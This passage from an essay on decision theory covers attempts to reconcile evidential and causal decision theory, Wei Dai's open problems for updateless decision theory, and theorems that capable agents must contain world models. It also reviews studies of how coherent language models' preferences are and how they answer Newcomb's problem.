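Some philosophers have tried to show that EDT and CDT conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the agent's little finger tickles whenever the opaque box is full. Once she has checked for a tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. She would then take both boxes whether she followed EDT or CDT.

In the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that, before choosing, an agent in Newcomb's problem can already have the evidence her choice would give her. The predictor must be relying on something that influences her choice. Eells thought that if she is rational, it can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she has worked out what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

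To see how much self-knowledge this takes, let g be the gap between the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and the probability that it is full if she takes two. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing is ahead by

$1,000,000 × g − $1,000.

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, g starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $799,000 higher than from two-boxing. Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when g falls below 0.001.

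Skyrms showed that she might never get that far. He assumed that the gap closes as she becomes certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, the gap is large, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 her two options look equally good, so she has no reason to lean further either way. She stays almost certain that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she was already close to certain at the start.

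Huttegger thinks Skyrms has her stop too soon. When the options look equally good, the gap is still 0.001, so she could learn more by examining her own attitudes. Huttegger therefore lets the gap keep closing for as long as she deliberates, whatever she expects to do. She may lean towards one box at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001 and two-boxing looks better. She then becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, until she is certain. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point, and that the result doesn't depend on exactly how fast the gap closes.

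The argument assumes that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. Huttegger calls this acting with integrity. If she suspects that something else influences her choice, and that the predictor knows about it, the gap may remain and she may take one box. This is a demanding assumption, because even a gap of one percentage point would make one-boxing worth $9,000 more in expectation. An agent who has heard that the predictor got 99% of its forecasts right might well conclude that it knows something about her that she doesn't.

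Gallow adds that people don't always know their own credences and desires, and that someone might choose without thinking at all. EDT would still favour one box for her, since she has done nothing to close the gap. Huttegger answers this kind of objection by saying that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, as followed by agents able to use them.

Even where the reconciliation works, only followers of EDT change their choice, and they end up taking both boxes, as followers of CDT already do. Someone who accepted EDT because one-boxers get rich has little reason to welcome this result.

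### When to judge a plan

The work on UDT and FDT started a different dispute, about when an agent should evaluate her plans. A commenter on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* ranked three theories by the kinds of payoffs they can handle. CDT works well when the payoff depends only on what the agent physically does. Timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, also covers payoffs that depend on the kind of decision she makes in her actual situation. UDT covers payoffs that depend on what she would have done in situations that never came up.

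The counterfactual mugging is a problem of this last kind. After a coin toss, a predictor asks for $100. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to someone willing to hand over the $100.

| | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| Value now | −$100 | $0 |

Everyone can agree on these numbers, and also that the agent should have bound herself to pay before the toss if she could. Schwarz likewise says that one should bind oneself to take one box before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast, but he means turning one's future self into something like an automaton, which no longer makes a decision. The agent in the counterfactual mugging hasn't bound herself and can still keep her $100. Followers of CDT and EDT go by the bottom row and refuse, while followers of UDT go by the top row and pay.

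The two sides in Newcomb's problem agree that the agent should use everything she knows, but a follower of UDT pays even though she knows exactly what each option will bring her. According to a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Greene's approach gives a similar result if we use it to compare dispositions instead of acts. It then favours taking one box even when the agent can see what is in both. In another essay in the collection, Chrisoula Andreou asks whether it can ever be rational to choose an option that one knows to be the worst available.

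If she shouldn't judge the plan now, she needs to know which earlier point to judge it from. If she first hears about the game after the toss, she never had a chance to approve the plan, so she has to imagine what she would have thought of it. If she imagines judging it before she knew anything about this predictor, she also has to consider other predictors she might have met, including one who would have paid $10,000 to people who refuse.

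Suppose the predictor looks up whether the trillionth digit of π is even instead of tossing a coin. Before working it out, she would have given each answer a probability of 1/2, so a plan to pay would again have been worth $4,950. But once she has done the calculation, she can see that the digit couldn't have been anything else. To justify paying, she has to reason as if she didn't yet know the result. She needs some mathematics to evaluate any plan, so she needs a way to decide how much of her mathematical knowledge to set aside.

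### Dai's list of open problems

Wei Dai first described UDT in 2009. In 2023, he suggested in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it had raised more questions than it answered, and he wasn't sure it was even on the right track. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have interested more academic philosophers if it hadn't presented FDT as a clear advance. He listed seven major problems and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. One was the mixed population in which followers of CDT do better than cooperators. That problem and four of the others show how much the questions have changed since 1969.

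**Caring about oneself.** Suppose a woman is about to step into a machine that will make two copies of her, one in a left room and one in a right room. The copy on the left can take $100, but the copy on the right will then lose $200. Beforehand, the woman has an even chance of finding herself in either room, so a plan to take the money is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $200 = −$50 to her. Once she knows she is on the left, taking it is worth $100. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents rank whole worlds and don't care which person in them they are. But people do seem to care, and Dai doesn't know what they should do about it.

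In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she won't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay c dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. If she cares about her total winnings, the expected value of buying each time is 0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × 2c, so she should pay up to 1/3 of a dollar. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 1/2 of a dollar. According to UDT, the dispute is only about which of these she cares about. Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where such preferences are supposed to come from. The view also matters to anyone who thinks there is one correct credence, because it implies that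 there may not be one.

Two people have to agree on how to split $10, or they get nothing. If one visibly commits to taking $9, the other does best to accept $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit to $9, they get nothing. The same thing can happen between agents who never meet but can predict each other. If one works out what the other will do and adapts to it, she has in effect moved second, so each has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. She might avoid giving in by judging plans from an earlier point of view, before she knew what the other would do. But that again raises the question of how much reasoning she should set aside, and Dai says it isn't clear how to make the obvious version work.

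An agent who uses UDT or FDT has to consider what would be true if her decision procedure had a different output. She could treat the output as new evidence about mathematics, or suppose that the output is different while holding other mathematical facts fixed. This resembles the original disagreement between EDT and CDT, with mathematical facts in place of the contents of a box. Dai wanted to know how to define either kind of supposition, and whether agents who used the definitions would make reasonable decisions.

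Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, which studies what philosophy is and how people make progress in it.

### Two ways to read the record

A realist can say that the field has made the kind of progress we should expect in a hard subject. Nozick's readers had a puzzle and two conflicting intuitions, while decision theorists now have exact theories and know how accurate a predictor must be before the theories conflict, and what an agent must know about herself for the conflict to disappear. People have also changed their theories in response to cases, which suggests that they aren't just defending a favourite answer. Gallow, for example, is a two-boxer who came to think that CDT needed revising. CDT, timeless decision theory and UDT could even look like a series of increasingly general theories, each covering problems that the last one didn't.

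The survey results are hard to explain on this reading. If philosophers were slowly discovering the right answer to Newcomb's problem, we might expect at least a small shift over eleven years among people who answered twice. A realist also has to explain why philosophers who specialize in decision theory and readers of LessWrong lean so strongly in opposite directions. She could say that one group is mistaken, but each group says that about the other. The series of more general theories looks like progress only to those who already think that an agent should be paid for what she would have done, and Wells and MacAskill would see each theory as a bigger mistake than the last.

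An anti-realist can point to the growing number of theories. In 2017 Oesterheld tried to list and categorize them all, including obscure and unpublished ones, in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*. Egan's cases led to several repairs of CDT, and in 2026 *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* still described the debate over FDT as an impasse. If each theory just makes a different set of intuitions precise, it isn't surprising that people keep inventing new theories.

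But if nothing constrained the theories except their inventors' tastes, it would be odd for Gallow, Barnett and Wedgwood to reach the same verdict in every choice between two options. It would also be odd for the early versions of CDT to be equivalent, if Joyce is right that they are. The anti-realist can reply that these philosophers read the same journals and started from similar intuitions. That explains why they all wanted Paul not to press the button, but it doesn't as easily explain why their formulas also agree about cases that none of them had in mind.

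Most of this agreement is among people who already take both boxes. It is some evidence that causal intuitions have a definite structure that different people can find, which would support structural realism. Evidence for uniqueness would also require agreement between one-boxers and two-boxers, and the surveys show no sign of it.

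## Whether capable agents come to share one structure

Surveys record what people think about rational choice. If structural realism or convergence is true, agents themselves should also show signs of it, including those that have never encountered Newcomb's problem. Agents that do well in many different situations should have something important in common, whether evolution or training produced them.

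### What a successful agent must know

Capable agents might all need a model of the world. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that some best controller always responds to a given state in the same way, which could be trivially true. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, and Richens and Everitt proved something closer to that claim.

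Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. If she can still make good decisions, and could do so after any other change of this kind, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all cases, we could work out the causes and effects relevant to such an agent's success just from how its decisions vary with the changes. If its decisions are good but not perfect, we get an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

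The theorem applies whether or not anyone tells the agent which change has occurred, but it requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the facts that determine their success, such as diagnoses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act on their surroundings and can pursue many different goals.

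Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. Before it starts pushing, it must commit to opening the door either at most k times in 100 pushes or more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90, switching somewhere around 70. We can therefore estimate how often the door opens from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot.

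The estimate gets better as the agent handles longer goals. If P is the true probability of some result, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with δ = 0.1, this is about 7 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.7 points when n is 10,001.

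Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply. The method still recovered how their world worked with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action are an exception. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not by how much.

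### What the theorems leave open

These results support a limited kind of convergence. People who agree might have learned their answers from each other, as the previous section discussed, but the agents in the 20-state world did not. Their choices reflected how that world worked because agents can't reach distant goals reliably without that information.

The theorems don't imply that agents will share any values, though. A robot that wants the door open and a robot that wants it shut both need to know that it opens 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals as given and work out what it must know to achieve them.

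The theorems also give no reason to prefer one decision theory over another. In the 2025 theorem, the agent can see the whole state of its world, and what happens next depends only on that state and its action. This rules out anything like Newcomb's opaque box, so CDT and EDT recommend the same actions. In a world with hidden boxes, one-boxers and two-boxers could have identical models of that world, since they already agree about how often the predictor is right.

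In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extended the results to agents that do well only on average, that sometimes choose at random, and that can't see everything. But he also proved that an agent can perform perfectly without having the information to say what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a doctor knows that 70% of patients recover on one drug and 70% on another. She can choose well between them without knowing whether a patient who recovered on the first would have recovered on the second.

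Nayebi found that what an agent must contain depends on the tasks it faces. Under some further assumptions, any two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tasks must draw the same distinctions between situations, although they may encode them differently. Agents that face different tasks may have less in common.

A structural realist can still be encouraged that such short theorems apply to agents regardless of how they were built. The theorems are also more informative in one way than those of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage. Richens and colleagues point out that we could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing, whereas their method recovers facts about the world from an agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent consults its model or plans with it, only that its choices contain the information. The model may also be as complicated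 as the world it describes, so a mind could satisfy the theorems and still be as messy as Ngo thought minds were in 2018.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Researchers have looked for a shared structure of preference in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, because models don't always give the same answer. Then they looked for utilities that would explain the choices.

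Larger models had more coherent preferences. If a model chose between outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, like the coffee drinker's preferences about sugar. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. These models also valued a lottery closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

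*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and animals. On average, a single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to construct it. But the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a model's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what it will work towards.

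*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' inconsistent answers could not be explained as random noise around a single ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues had treated them. With only random noise, a model that chose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 90% of the time should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. The paper found significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it tested, and they remained when it held fixed the wording of the question and the order of the options.

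A ranking that predicts 94% of choices is compatible with this, because the remaining 6% could follow a pattern. For example, a model might use different rankings on different occasions. Each ranking could be consistent, yet the combination could still produce cycles, as with the company directors who vote on three plans. If so, Ngo's picture of an agent as a coalition might describe these models better than a single utility function does.

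Models are less consistent when they have to give numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that $50 would make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent inconsistencies of this kind. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so a model could do this badly and still have coherent preferences of its own.

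*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models' beliefs and preferences about philosophical and similar questions were consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A. As of August 2026, the best models were still far from perfectly consistent.

Even perfect coherence would leave the main dispute open, since followers of CDT and EDT can both have complete and transitive preferences.

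### An inconsistency that people and models share

People are very capable agents, and they are inconsistent in some predictable ways. A well-known example is how they value money they will receive later. According to Mazeika and colleagues, people tend to discount the future hyperbolically, valuing an amount A after a delay of t months at roughly A/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience.

Suppose k is 0.25 and a woman can have $100 now or $120 in a month. The later sum is worth 120/1.25 = $96 to her, so she takes the $100. But if the choice is between $100 in 12 months and $120 in 13 months, the sums are worth $25 and about $28 to her, so she prefers the $120. A year later she will change her mind without having learned anything new. If she pays $1 now to switch from the $100 to the $120 and $1 in a year to switch back, she will have spent $2 to get the $100 she started with. Someone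 who discounted by the same percentage every month would never reverse her preference in this way.

Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of one month to five years. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Among the models whose answers were consistent enough to produce a curve, the hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better, and discounting by a fixed percentage fitted them worse.

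Larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences, but their choices came closer to a pattern that leads people to undo their own plans. Only the first trend supports realists who expect capable agents to become coherent. The simplest explanation for both trends may be that larger models are better at reproducing what people write.

### How language models answer Newcomb's problem

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how well language models understand problems like Newcomb's and which answers they favour. According to Epoch AI, the test now has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 about what the agent should do. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. In the 2024 study, models that understood decision theory better were also more likely to favour EDT over CDT.

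Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern among newer Anthropic models. Models also understood the problems better and agreed with EDT more often when they had more computing time per question. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Fable 5 was getting 98% of the objective questions right, so confusion about the theories can't explain much of what the best models now prefer.

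EDT and FDT agree on most of the test's questions, so it is hard to tell which theory a model is following. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it sided with FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT.

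Less formal tests support the same conclusion. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* reported that every model its author tried in 2025 took one box. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported the same for seven newer models from different companies. Six of the seven also answered the smoking case, and all six chose to smoke, as FDT recommends.

The author of the 2026 test then asked what the models would do if the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives

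- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = about $991
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = about $1,010

FDT gives the same figures, so all three theories now recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok did roughly the same calculation, found that two boxes had the higher expected value, and still took one. One-boxing would be right on the evidential calculation only if the predictor were accurate more than 99.95% of the time. Grok's answer therefore looks more like loyalty to one-boxing than like an application of EDT or FDT. (The author tried only a few prompts and noticed that the wording affected the models' confidence.)

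### Why the models' agreement is weak evidence

The seven language models had probably learned from many of the same books, articles and forum posts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, like agreement among decision theorists who had the same teachers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models also had more similar utilities, and suspected that overlapping training data caused this.

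More philosophers take two boxes than one, so the models can't simply be repeating the majority view. They might be repeating LessWrong. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing* noticed that some of the models' answers called the predictor "Omega", a name the commenter didn't think most philosophers would use. The author agreed that this was evidence, but was surprised that none of the answers mentioned timeless, updateless or functional decision theory.

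By 2026 the connection was easier to see. In one of Anthropic's questions, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million. The predictor sends it only if she will pay and no scandal is coming, or if she will refuse and a scandal is coming that will cost her $150 million. EDT recommends paying, because paying would be good news about the scandal, whereas CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Mythos 5 also recommended refusing. In its reasoning, it identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, noted that they argue for refusing, and concluded that refusing was the expected answer.

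It is harder to explain why models favour EDT or FDT more when they have longer to think, since the extra time doesn't change what they were trained on. Perhaps they are discovering that the arguments for one-boxing are better, or they may just have more time to recall those arguments and work out what the questioner wants. A more informative experiment would use models that had learned to reason well without reading anything about decision theory. If they invented something like FDT, that would be much better evidence for convergence.

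Even independent agents could behave alike for reasons unrelated to rationality. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, might push models towards CDT. Suppose programmers had copies of a model play prisoner's dilemmas against each other and reinforced the choices that scored above average. Defectors would score higher, as in Dai's mixed population, so training would favour defection until every copy defected. If the programmers instead rewarded each group of copies for its total score, training would favour cooperation.

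Either method could make thousands of models agree, but their agreement would not show which choice was rational, because causal and evidential decision theorists could both have predicted the results. People and larger language models already discount the future in similar ways, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is therefore rational to pay to change a plan and then pay again to change it back.
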